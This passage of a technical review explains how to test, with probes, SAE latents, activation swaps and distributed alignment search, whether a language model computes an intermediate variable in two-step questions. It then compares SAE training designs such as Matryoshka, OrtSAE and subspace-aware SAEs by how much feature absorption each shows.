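When a probe succeeds, we can use its direction to find which latents carry X. Let $w$ be that direction, scaled to length one. As before, $h$ is the model's activation and $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. Let $d_i$ be that latent's decoder column and $e$ the reconstruction error.

Comparing the prompt with one about a city in another state removes the SAE's constant decoder bias. If $h'$, $z'_i$ and $e'$ are the values on the second prompt, then

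$$w \cdot (h - h') = \sum_i (z_i - z'_i)\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (e - e').$$

Suppose a prompt about Dallas scores 3.0 higher on the Texas probe than one about Chicago. The difference might divide up as follows.

| Source | Change in activation | Cosine with the probe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" latent | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| "Dallas" latent | 4.0 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| "Southern cities" latent | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
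| All other latents | | | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction error | | | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.0 |

The "Dallas" latent supplies 73% of the difference, which suggests absorption. If six latents had supplied 0.4 each, splitting would be more likely. If the error had supplied most of the difference, the dictionary would have failed to capture the variable.

This test can distinguish the two models in the earlier worked example that had identical attribution graphs. The "Dallas" latent contributes 1 along the Texas direction in the model that computed Texas and 0 in the model that had memorised the answer.

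For a transcoder, the same sum covers only what one MLP writes, so the analyst has to add up the contributions from all earlier layers, including what attention heads bring in from other positions.

Unrelated latents usually overlap a little with any direction, so a small contribution is not evidence by itself. A more serious problem is that the best direction for reading X may differ from the direction in which the model writes it. Suppose one coordinate of the activation holds X plus an unrelated quantity N, and another holds N alone. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so its direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, although the model writes X along $(1,0)$. A latent that writes only to the second coordinate would then seem to affect X. Repeating the calculation using the difference between the average Texas activation and the average for other states as the direction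 avoids this error when N is unrelated to the state.

Projection also leaves open whether the model uses what a latent carries, which takes an intervention to find out.

### Swapping the value of X

The Dallas swap tested the two-step account's specific prediction that changing only the state from Texas to California should change the answer to "Sacramento". A fall in the probability of "Austin" would be much weaker evidence, because almost any damage to the activations could cause it.

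Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, exchange two concepts in the following way. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the directions for Texas and California, and put them side by side in a matrix $V$. Then

$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big),$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, so that $c$ holds the activation's coordinates along the two directions, and $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 3.0 of Texas and 0.2 of California would have 0.2 of Texas and 3.0 of California afterwards. Everything at right angles to the two directions stays the same.

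If the analyst copies a larger part of an activation from another prompt, the copy may include that prompt's final answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick guarded against this by copying between tasks that share only their first step. Both tasks were to find a word's opposite and translate it, one into Spanish and the other into German. If the activation copied from the German prompt holds only the opposite of that prompt's word, the model should produce that opposite in Spanish when given the Spanish task.

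On average, the original answer fell by 0.95 on their measure and the predicted Spanish word rose by 0.20. The German translation of the new opposite rose by 0.24, so the copy had also brought over some information about the other task or its answer. A swap between two arithmetic tasks, "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double", mainly raised the other prompt's own answer. The patch may therefore have moved a finished answer and no intermediate variable.

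A swap with no effect is hard to interpret. The analyst may have made it before the model computed X or after a later layer had already used it, or another position may hold a second copy. A useful control is to make the same swap on a prompt that asks for the state itself. If the swap does not change "Texas" to "California" there, its failure on the question about capitals is little evidence that the step is absent.

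### Distributed alignment search and its critics

*Distributed alignment search* learns which part of the activation to swap. It needs neither a latent nor a probe. Let $R$ be a matrix of $k$ rows, each of length one and at right angles to the others. For a base prompt about Dallas and a source prompt about Oakland, the method computes

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + R^{\top}R\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

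This replaces the base activation's coordinates in a $k$-dimensional subspace with those of the source and leaves the others unchanged. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts $R$ over many pairs of prompts until the model gives the answer the two-step account predicts. The analyst then measures how often the prediction holds on held-out pairs.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised the best-known objection to such searches. Training rewards any subspace that produces the predicted answer, even through a pathway the model does not normally use.

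Two coordinates are enough to show how. Suppose the first is $-1$ for Texas and $1$ for California, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on every normal prompt, but later layers would make the model answer "Sacramento" if it were 1. The base activation is $(-1, 0)$ and the source activation is $(1, 0)$. Swapping along the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The model now outputs "Sacramento", although it never uses either coordinate to answer this question. The first coordinate supplied the information about the state, and the second supplied an otherwise dormant effect.

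The analyst can check for this by swapping only the part of the direction that later layers read. Here, that part is the second coordinate, which is 0 in both prompts, so the swap has no effect. Some of the method's developers replied that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions by this standard. They attributed the practical examples of illusions to how their critics had trained and evaluated the subspaces.

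Varying the second step is a stricter test and does not require settling this dispute. A dormant pathway that happens to produce "Sacramento" is unlikely to produce "Los Angeles" when the question is about the state's largest city. If a subspace trained only on capitals also gives the right answers to several other questions about California, a shared representation of the state is by far the simpler explanation.

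### Cutting the link between writer and reader

A successful swap shows that the model can use X, but not that it needs X for the original answer. Cutting the link tests this. Suppose the earlier tests suggest that layer 8 writes Texas and that the MLP in layer 15 reads it. The analyst can remove X from the input of that MLP alone:

$$\tilde{x} = x - (w \cdot x - \mu)\,w,$$

where $\mu$ is the average value of $w \cdot x$ on prompts about other states. The MLP computes its output from $\tilde{x}$, while the residual stream keeps the original $x$, so other components can still read Texas. If the model stops answering "Austin" but still names a capital, the MLP probably needed the state.

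The model also has to move information from the position of "Dallas" to the final position, and researchers can block the attention that carries it. But this blocks information about the city as well as the state, so it would also stop a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

Blocking attention only in certain layers makes the test more informative. If Texas is not decodable before layer 8, the analyst can block attention from the final position to "Dallas" in layers 0 to 7. This would not affect a model that copies Texas to the final position in layer 8 or later. If the answer changes, the model relied on information that moved before layer 8, perhaps the city itself.

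Work on editing models' knowledge supports focusing on the layers that read X. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) changed facts in three models and then asked two-step questions that depended on the new facts. The researchers checked whether the bridge entity's activation looked more like the new entity or the old one in the layers that read it. With editing methods that do not adjust this activation directly, the models correctly answered 36–45% of the questions where it looked more like the new entity in most of those layers, and 14–24% of the rest. This is a correlation, but it held within each of the three models.

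Cutting can give a false alarm, because the edited input may be unlike anything the MLP normally receives. To check for this, the analyst should make the same cut on questions that do not need the state, such as which country Dallas is in. If those answers change too, the cut is causing general damage.

The opposite error occurs when the answer survives because another layer also reads X. To argue for a shortcut, the analyst has to remove X from every later layer and position, then train new probes to check that it is gone, since removing one direction may leave the same information in others. If the model still answers "Austin" and the new probes don't detect X, a shortcut becomes the most likely explanation.

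### Evidence that models do take shortcuts

Studies of two-step questions show that this outcome is a real possibility. In 2024, Yang and colleagues used interventions to test whether language models perform each step and whether the two steps occur together. Biran and colleagues then located the steps with Patchscopes and found them at different layers and positions. They corrected some wrong answers by *back-patching*, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and continues the run from there. These corrections are consistent with the model working out the bridge entity too late to use the layers that hold the second fact.

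These results support the two-step account for some questions, but other work found models that skipped the first step. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which models still answered certain multi-step questions correctly after researchers removed their knowledge of the first fact. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning research, describes neurons that link the first entity directly to the last, and reports that performance fell by nearly a factor of three when researchers removed such shortcuts. In arithmetic, models often use a rough rule that ignores the order of the numbers, even for operations where the order matters.

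Khandelwal and Pavlick found both methods in one model. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B at every layer and recorded the highest *reciprocal rank* the intermediate answer reached, which is 1 if it is the top word, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. When the model translated a word's opposite into Spanish, the opposite appeared clearly before the translation, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, the director did not appear at all.

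In 82% of examples, the intermediate answer was either clearly absent or clearly present, with a highest reciprocal rank below 0.1 or at least 0.5, respectively. It tended to be absent in tasks where adding one fixed vector to the input's embedding approximates the direction for the final answer ($r^2 = 0.65$). A task's accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate answer appeared ($r^2 = 0.22$), so a correct answer is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

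A missing signal in the logit lens does not prove that the model took a shortcut. The researchers looked only for the first token of each name, such as "Martin" for Martin Scorsese, and a model could represent a director without promoting his first name. However, Patchscopes gave similar results, and copying activations generally had less effect on the examples with no visible intermediate. The prompts also gave only a film and a year, without stating the relation. A prompt that states the relation, such as "the state containing Dallas", may make the model more likely to work out the state.

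Newer models still combine remembered facts unreliably. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models including Kimi, DeepSeek and Nemotron on chains of facts. With two steps, every model combined the facts correctly every time when the prompt contained them, but only 37–64% of the time when it had to recall them. With four or more steps, models working from memory succeeded at most 12% of the time.

If models often fail to combine two facts they know, an analyst should start out less confident that a correct answer came from two steps. In the earlier calculation for a silent latent with 58% recall, lowering the starting probability of the step from 80% to 50% lowers the final probability from 63% to 30%.

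### Latents mistaken for reasoning steps

An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of treating an active latent as a reasoning step when it responds to something else. Researchers often look for "reasoning features" by comparing a model's activations on written-out reasoning with those on ordinary text and picking the latents that differ most. But reasoning texts also share words such as "wait", "but" and "let". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a sparsity penalty favours latents for such words.

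Their model of a reasoning text's activation is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to another. They treat $g$ as random noise spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The dictionary is perfect, with one column for each direction, so any loss comes from the penalty. With an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best code sets every coordinate smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero and shrinks the others by $\lambda/2$.

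Their theorem states that the average squared length recovered from the varying part is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}.$$

Let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.4$. The code keeps the cue at a strength of 0.8, regardless of how many directions the rest of the reasoning is spread over. With 25 directions, the code recovers at most 48% of the squared length of the rest. The limit falls to 5.4% with 100 directions and 0.007% with 400, because each coordinate becomes too small to justify an active latent, even though together the coordinates are as strong as the cue.

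Absorption occurs only when one feature implies another, but this effect depends only on how many directions a concept occupies. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, because real reasoning is not random noise and a trained SAE is not a perfect dictionary.

The experiments tested the 100 most promising latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The researchers inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate a latent into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this caused a statistically significant increase in activation for 45% to 90% of the latents, though some of the increases were small. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, on one dataset of mathematics problems, 23 of the 100 latents showed a large effect and 55 showed a negligible one.

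The researchers then examined 248 latents that had passed this test. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each latent responds to. It then wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the latent would not activate. None of the 248 met the standard for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to set phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

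This is good evidence that a latent shouldn't be labelled "reasoning" just because it is more active on reasoning texts. But SAEs may still contain information about reasoning spread over many latents, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Their standard is also hard for any latent to meet. The "starts with S" latent would fail it because it doesn't fire on "short", although it tracks a real feature on most words. They also looked for latents that represent reasoning in general, not latents that represent one value in one chain of reasoning, such as Texas.

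They also amplified three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and accuracy on competition mathematics fell for two of the three latents. These drops do not show what a latent represents, because amplifying almost any direction enough can disrupt a model.

The same problem occurs in attribution graphs. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that need several facts with questions that need one. A latent in layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B appeared in the graphs of 71 multi-fact prompts and no single-fact prompts, so it looked like a reasoning latent. But the examples that activate it showed that it responds to a choice between two options, such as "formal or casual", so it had picked up the form of the questions.

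A "Texas" latent should still be active when a prompt refers to a Texan city in unfamiliar words, and inactive when words associated with Texas appear in a question about somewhere else. Even if it passes both tests, only a swap intervention can show whether the model uses what the latent detects.

### Tracing and reading X without a latent for it

Palit and colleagues build attribution graphs for a probe's score, $w \cdot x$ at a chosen layer and position, instead of for the model's answer. For a Texas probe, such a graph would show how the Texas direction arose even if "Texas" had no latent of its own.

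They compared these graphs with ordinary ones for four concepts, including toxicity and truthfulness. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off latents that appeared only in the toxicity probe's graph lowered the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the model's next token on any prompt. Switching off latents that appeared only in the ordinary graph changed the next token on every prompt but lowered the score by just 0.7.

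This suggests that ordinary graphs can omit much of how a concept arises. However, the contrast is partly built in, because the researchers excluded latents that appeared in both graphs. The separation was also less clear for truthfulness. Switching off the latents found only in the probe's graph changed the next token on 25% of prompts in Gemma-2-2B, and left the truthfulness score almost unchanged in Llama 3.2 1B.

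A graph that targets the probe for an intermediate variable covers only the first half of the chain. It can show how the model got from Dallas to Texas, but not whether it used Texas to get to Austin. Flaws in the dictionary also affect the graph. If a "Dallas" latent has absorbed Texas, it would appear as the source of the Texas direction, which is useful to know, but a CLT could still attribute a later layer's computation to an early latent.

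Gurnee and colleagues read intermediate steps without any trained dictionary. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in an activation at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, at the same position and all later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix $J_\ell$, and then compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big),$$

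where $W_U$ is the matrix that gives each token its score, norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later.

In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. Halfway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" at early layers, then "nine", and then "seven". The intermediate result appeared before the final answer, although neither number was in the text being copied.

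This readout doesn't prove that the model computed seven from nine, but the directions do affect behaviour. After the model had silently chosen an item from a category, such as a sport, the researchers swapped that item's direction for another item's. The new item then appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

The lens can miss variables too. Its readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and its basic form covers only concepts with single-token names. It also misses information that the model uses without being ready to name it. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage that required an adjective next, it produced one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. The word did appear when the model was asked what part of speech would come next.

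Some lenses tend to miss intermediate steps. The *tuned lens* uses a separate map at each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, it tends to show the answer instead of those steps. An analyst who used only this lens could conclude that the model had skipped a step when the lens had missed it because of how it was trained.

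A graph's overall shape may also be informative when its labels are unreliable. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to spot wrong steps in Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning, using graph properties such as the number of nodes and how influence is spread among them. On synthetic arithmetic, it gave a wrong step a higher error score than a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best alternative. The classifier could help an analyst find faulty computations, but it can't show which variable is missing.

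### What each result permits

The conclusions in the table depend on the controls described above having worked. They apply only to the prompts tested, since a model may take two steps for one city and a shortcut for another.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| No latent for X is active | None about the model without the latent's recall on similar prompts |
| Probes for X fail at every layer and position | Weak evidence that X is absent |
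| A probe finds X on held-out cities | The activations contain X, but the model may not use it |
| A latent with another label supplies most of the X direction | Absorption is likely |
| Several latents each supply part of the X direction | Splitting is likely |
| The reconstruction error supplies most of the X direction | The dictionary has failed to capture X |
| Swapping X gives the predicted answer to one question | The model can use X, unless the swap also moved the answer or activated a dormant pathway |
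| Swapping X gives the predicted answers to several different questions | Later steps share a representation of X |
| Removing X from one reader changes the answer | The original answer depends on X through that reader |
| Swapping X works, but the answer survives the removal of X everywhere | The model can take two steps but also has a shortcut |
| Swapping X fails, and the answer survives the removal of X everywhere | The model probably skipped the step |
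| A latent labelled X responds to typical words where X is irrelevant | The label is wrong or too broad, so the latent's activity is not evidence of the step |

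## Training dictionaries that keep general features

Testing whether a model computes and uses one variable takes labelled prompts, probes and interventions, and researchers have to repeat this work for each new variable. A dictionary whose general latents had no gaps would save much of that effort, and several groups have tried to produce one by changing the training objective. Adjusting the dictionary's width or L0, which researchers already choose, does not reliably remove absorption.

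### Narrow dictionaries and feature hedging

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a 300-latent dictionary for a small model trained on children's stories. One of its latents activated on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In a 1,000-latent dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer activated on "Lily", which had its own latent. The smaller dictionary had kept the general latent intact because it had no room for the specific ones.

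Narrowing a dictionary can therefore prevent absorption, but it causes *feature hedging*, in which a dictionary with too few latents merges correlated features, as when the "dog" latent takes on part of the "labrador" direction. Hedging can also occur when neither feature is nested in the other. *Feature Hedging* (2025), by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, tested a feature that was present on 20% of the inputs containing a second feature and on 10% of the others. An SAE too narrow for both features mixed them when the L1 penalty was weak. A penalty 100 times stronger prevented the mixing, because a mixed latent is active slightly more often. An SAE with enough latents recovered both features.

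Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty when a dictionary has room for a specific feature, and hedging lowers the reconstruction error when it doesn't. A dictionary of any practical width probably has room for some specific features but not others, so it can have both faults at once.

Some evidence favours wide dictionaries. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that larger SAEs for two embedding models recovered a growing set of stable features, including features at each level of a hierarchy. But stability would not rule out absorption, because an absorbed parent's latent can keep exactly the right decoder column. It could reappear in every larger dictionary and still fail to fire on some inputs where the parent feature is present.

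### A wrong L0 mixes features

Setting L0 too low has much the same effect as using too few latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built a toy model with five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so an average input contained two. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. The researchers then started a second SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction.

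When the correlation was negative, those latents took on a negative amount of it. This could affect the swaps that researchers use to test intermediate variables. A token rarely refers to two American states at once, so if L0 is too low, a "Texas" latent might also subtract a little of "California". Switching off the Texas latent would then strengthen California slightly, and the swap would look more effective than it should.

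Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. In a larger toy model, inputs contained 11 of 50 features on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and here they would have chosen the trained SAE over the correct dictionary.

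Starting training with too low an L0 can also leave an SAE with wrong features even after the L0 is corrected. An SAE that began at an L0 of 2 and moved up to 11 during training kept many wrong features, while one that began at 20 and moved down to 11 still learned the right ones.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect measure. Mixed latents share components, which makes their decoder columns more similar. For a dictionary with $n$ latents and decoder columns $d_i$, the measure is the average similarity over all pairs:

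$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)| .$$

The measure was lowest at the true L0 in the toy model. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and probes that read only a few latents worked best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out very low L0 values than at finding the best one, and there may be no single best value. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

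Even the correct L0 would not prevent absorption. In the BatchTopK experiment by Chanin and colleagues, L0 was slightly too low for the features present. With a high enough L0, the faithful dictionary could reconstruct the inputs as well as the absorbed one, so the loss would favour neither. With an L1 penalty, the absorbed dictionary would still have the lower loss.

Measurements on real models differ on whether raising L0 reduces absorption. SAEBench found less absorption at a higher L0 in Gemma-2-2B. In GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi found that the average first-letter absorption of BatchTopK SAEs with 24,576 latents rose from 9% at an L0 of 60 to 32% at an L0 of 240.

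### Matryoshka SAEs

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries of increasing size. The smallest consists of the first few latents, the next adds more, and the largest contains them all. Each has to reconstruct the activation without help from the latents outside it. If $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

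$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes.

The earlier example with a parent $p$ and a child $c$ shows how this protects a parent. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%. Suppose the inner dictionary has one latent, for the parent, and the full dictionary adds a second for the child. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the parent's latent is inactive on $p+c$ and the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing. Its error on that input is then 2, compared with 1 if the parent's latent is active.

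The same inner dictionary is also too narrow for both features, which encourages hedging. If the parent's column tilts towards $c$ by an angle $\varphi$, the inner dictionary recovers a little of the child on $p+c$ but adds a little of it wrongly when the parent is alone. The full dictionary can correct the first input with its second latent, but it cannot correct the second, because activations cannot be negative. The sum of the two average errors is

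$$0.40\sin^2\varphi + 0.05\,(1-\sin 2\varphi),$$

which is lowest at about 7°.

| Dictionary | Inner error | Full error | Sum | Parent's latent on $p+c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | Active |
| Absorbed | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | Silent |
| Hedged by 7° | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 | Active |

So the Matryoshka loss favours a parent latent that is active in every case but has a slightly wrong direction, with about an eighth as much of $c$ as of $p$. A very strong sparsity penalty could still give absorption a lower loss, because the hedged dictionary needs two active latents on $p+c$. Hedging increases with the number of dictionaries that lack the child's latent. With five sizes, the parent latent's direction would contain about a twentieth as much of $c$ as of $p$ if only the smallest dictionary lacked the child's latent, and about a fifth if only the largest had it.

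This tradeoff is good for detecting whether "Texas" is present but worse for changing "Texas" alone, because changing the latent would also shift the activation partly along the Dallas direction.

The protection also depends on the two latents' positions in the dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used dictionary sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. If "Texas" and "Dallas" were both between positions 6,144 and 14,336, every dictionary that contained one would contain the other, and training would favor absorption as it does in an ordinary SAE. This could easily happen to an intermediate variable that is rare in ordinary text. Choosing the sizes at random during training would sometimes separate any pair, but fixed sizes scored slightly better in Gemma.

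In published tests, Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduced absorption. On synthetic data with a tree of nested features, an ordinary SAE's parent latents stopped firing when a child feature was present, while the Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had one latent that fired on female names without gaps, alongside separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue". In Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had a first-letter absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE trained on the same data. It also needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE.

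The Matryoshka SAE had modest drawbacks. It explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Larger Matryoshka dictionaries performed as well as or better than smaller ones on almost every measure, whereas other designs often got worse with size.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training still doesn't guarantee that the same useful latents will reappear in another run or at another L0.

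### Penalising similar directions

Absorption makes decoder columns more alike. In the two-feature example, the faithful columns are at right angles, while the absorbed ones have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore add a penalty on similar columns to the loss of a BatchTopK SAE:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\max_{j \ne i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2 .$$

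Comparing every pair would be slow, so at each step the method randomly divides the latents into groups of 8,192 and finds the most similar column within each group.

They compared four designs at layer 20 of two models, all with an L0 of 70.

| Design | Gemma-2-2B: absorption | Gemma-2-2B: variance explained | Llama 3 8B: absorption | Llama 3 8B: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 0.371 | 0.784 | 0.490 | 0.704 |
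| BatchTopK | 0.220 | 0.843 | 0.148 | 0.769 |
| OrtSAE | 0.095 | 0.836 | 0.070 | 0.762 |
| Matryoshka | 0.015 | 0.811 | 0.022 | 0.722 |

OrtSAE has less than half the absorption of BatchTopK and loses less than one percentage point of explained variance. The Matryoshka SAE nearly eliminates absorption but loses three to five points. Korznikov and colleagues include hedging among the Matryoshka SAE's drawbacks, and they prefer a method that avoids narrow inner dictionaries.

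In one example, a BatchTopK latent that activates only on "Queen" could be rebuilt from two OrtSAE latents, one for that word and one for royal titles in general. These two resemble a child feature and its parent, and the BatchTopK latent had apparently absorbed the parent.

Some absorption remains, possibly because the penalty squares the similarity and so hardly affects a weakly aligned absorber. The "short" latent that supplies the S direction in Gemma Scope has a similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S. If its similarity to the main S latent is about the same, the pair would contribute about 0.014 before averaging, compared with 0.5 for the pair in the toy example. Such an absorber would not stand out in an OrtSAE, where the average similarity between a column and its nearest neighbour is about 0.11.

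A penalty that forces similar columns apart could also make the dictionary less accurate, because a model may give related concepts overlapping directions, as it might for Texas and Dallas. *C²R* (2026) tries to penalise redundancy more selectively by scaling the penalty on similar latents according to how strongly they activate, partly to protect latents for rare features. It reports that adding this method to OrtSAE improves the results further.

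### Choosing latents in sequence

A hierarchical encoder could choose a general "parent" latent first and then encode what remains. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses *matching pursuit*, which picks the latent whose column best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Once the parent's contribution has been subtracted, later latents don't need to supply the parent's direction again.

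However, this order of selection does not by itself protect a parent feature. If the columns are $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, their inner products with the activation $p+c$ are 1 and 1.41. Matching pursuit therefore picks the absorbed column first, which leaves no residual for the parent's latent to reconstruct. Training would still have to keep the parent's direction out of the child's column.

### Groups of directions and tests beyond spelling

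The subspace-aware SAE of Dalili and Mahdavi changes what counts towards sparsity. Its latents come in groups, and it keeps the $s$ groups with the largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. If $E_k$ and $D_k$ are the encoder and decoder of group $k$, training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k \|D_k E_k\|_* .$$

The last term is a sum of singular values, which discourages a group from using more dimensions than it needs.

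If $p$ and $c$ share a group, representing both takes one active group, the same as representing $p$ alone, so folding them into one column saves nothing. But if they are in different groups, absorption still frees a group for another use. A six-dimensional group has room for a parent and only five children in mutually orthogonal directions, so it can't hold Texas and all of its well-known cities this way.

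For GPT-2 small, Dalili and Mahdavi trained 4,096 groups of six latents and kept 20 groups per token, which gives the same size and sparsity as an ordinary SAE with 24,576 latents and an L0 of 120. Besides first letters, they tested ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. Each family was a parent concept, such as "a weekday", and its members were the children. A linear probe for the family gave the direction that the main latents should represent.

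In the table, mean absorption includes partial cases, as the SAEBench score does, while full absorption counts only cases in which no main latent activates. The last column shows how well the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations, where 100% means it predicts as well as with the original activations.

| Design | Letters: mean | Letters: full | Families: mean | Families: full | Prediction kept |
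|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 22.8% | 52.7% | 25.0% | 99.6% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 21.4% | 55.2% | 29.6% | 99.7% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% | 25.2% | 99.6% |
| Subspace-aware | 11.3% | 8.7% | 23.9% | 10.9% | 98.7% |

In ordinary SAEs, mean absorption was about twice as high for the families as for first letters. Absorption therefore affects everyday concepts as well as spelling, and first-letter scores may understate it.

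The subspace-aware SAE's advantage on families is partly due to the scoring. Dalili and Mahdavi scored each group of six latents as one unit but the latents of ordinary SAEs one at a time. With groups of two, mean family absorption was 43.4%, close to the Matryoshka SAE's. The first-letter test is the fairer comparison because it used single latents for every design. On that test, the subspace-aware SAE did best at an L0 of 120 and 240, but BatchTopK was slightly better at 60.

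The Matryoshka result is harder to explain. The Matryoshka dictionary had the most first-letter absorption in this comparison, but by far the least in the tests by Bussmann and by Korznikov and their colleagues. Dalili and Mahdavi tested a different model and layer from the other two groups. First letters may be less prominent in GPT-2 small, which would have kept their latents out of the inner dictionaries, but nobody has tested this. For now, a low absorption score on one model is weak evidence that the same method will score low on another.

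An analyst can also use a group to identify which member of a family is present. A classifier reading one group of six latents identified the member 86% of the time, compared with 69% for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. The analyst needs labelled examples to train that classifier, because the individual coordinates within a group often have no clear meaning. Descriptions of the groups were also less accurate than descriptions of ordinary latents.

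### Lower absorption, but no tested reasoning step

None of the tests described above checks whether the dictionary has an active latent for an intermediate variable when the model is given a question it can answer by working out that variable. A lower score on first letters or families makes such a latent more likely but doesn't show that one exists.

The closest test to finding intermediate variables is RAVEL, in which researchers try to change a city's country without changing its language or continent. Korznikov and colleagues found that OrtSAE, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally on it, despite their very different absorption scores. This result should lower expectations for reducing absorption, because a country is much more like the intermediate variable "Texas" than a first letter is. But it isn't conclusive, because the SAEs had an L0 between 25 and 130, and SAEBench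 found that RAVEL scores peak above 400. A fault common to all three designs could therefore have hidden the benefit of less absorption. Korznikov and colleagues leave tracing circuits with OrtSAE to future work.

Dalili and Mahdavi showed that Mistral-7B uses what some of their groups represent. They gave the model a sentence that named a month, followed by the same sentence cut off just before the month. Removing the month group's subspace at the first mention lowered the probability of a month name from 86% to 41%, while removing other groups' subspaces or random ones hardly changed it. However, the month was already in the prompt, so the model only had to repeat it. The experiment doesn't show that the group would capture a month the model had to infer.

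### Dictionaries for reasoning text and reasoning steps

Training a dictionary on reasoning text could make it more or less likely to have latents for intermediate variables. Such text would mention some of these variables more often, so a variable too rare to get a latent in an ordinary dictionary might get one. But the text could also mention specific cases more often, which would encourage absorption because the saving from absorption grows with the child feature's frequency. For example, a corpus full of questions about Dallas would strengthen the incentive to absorb "Texas" into "Dallas".

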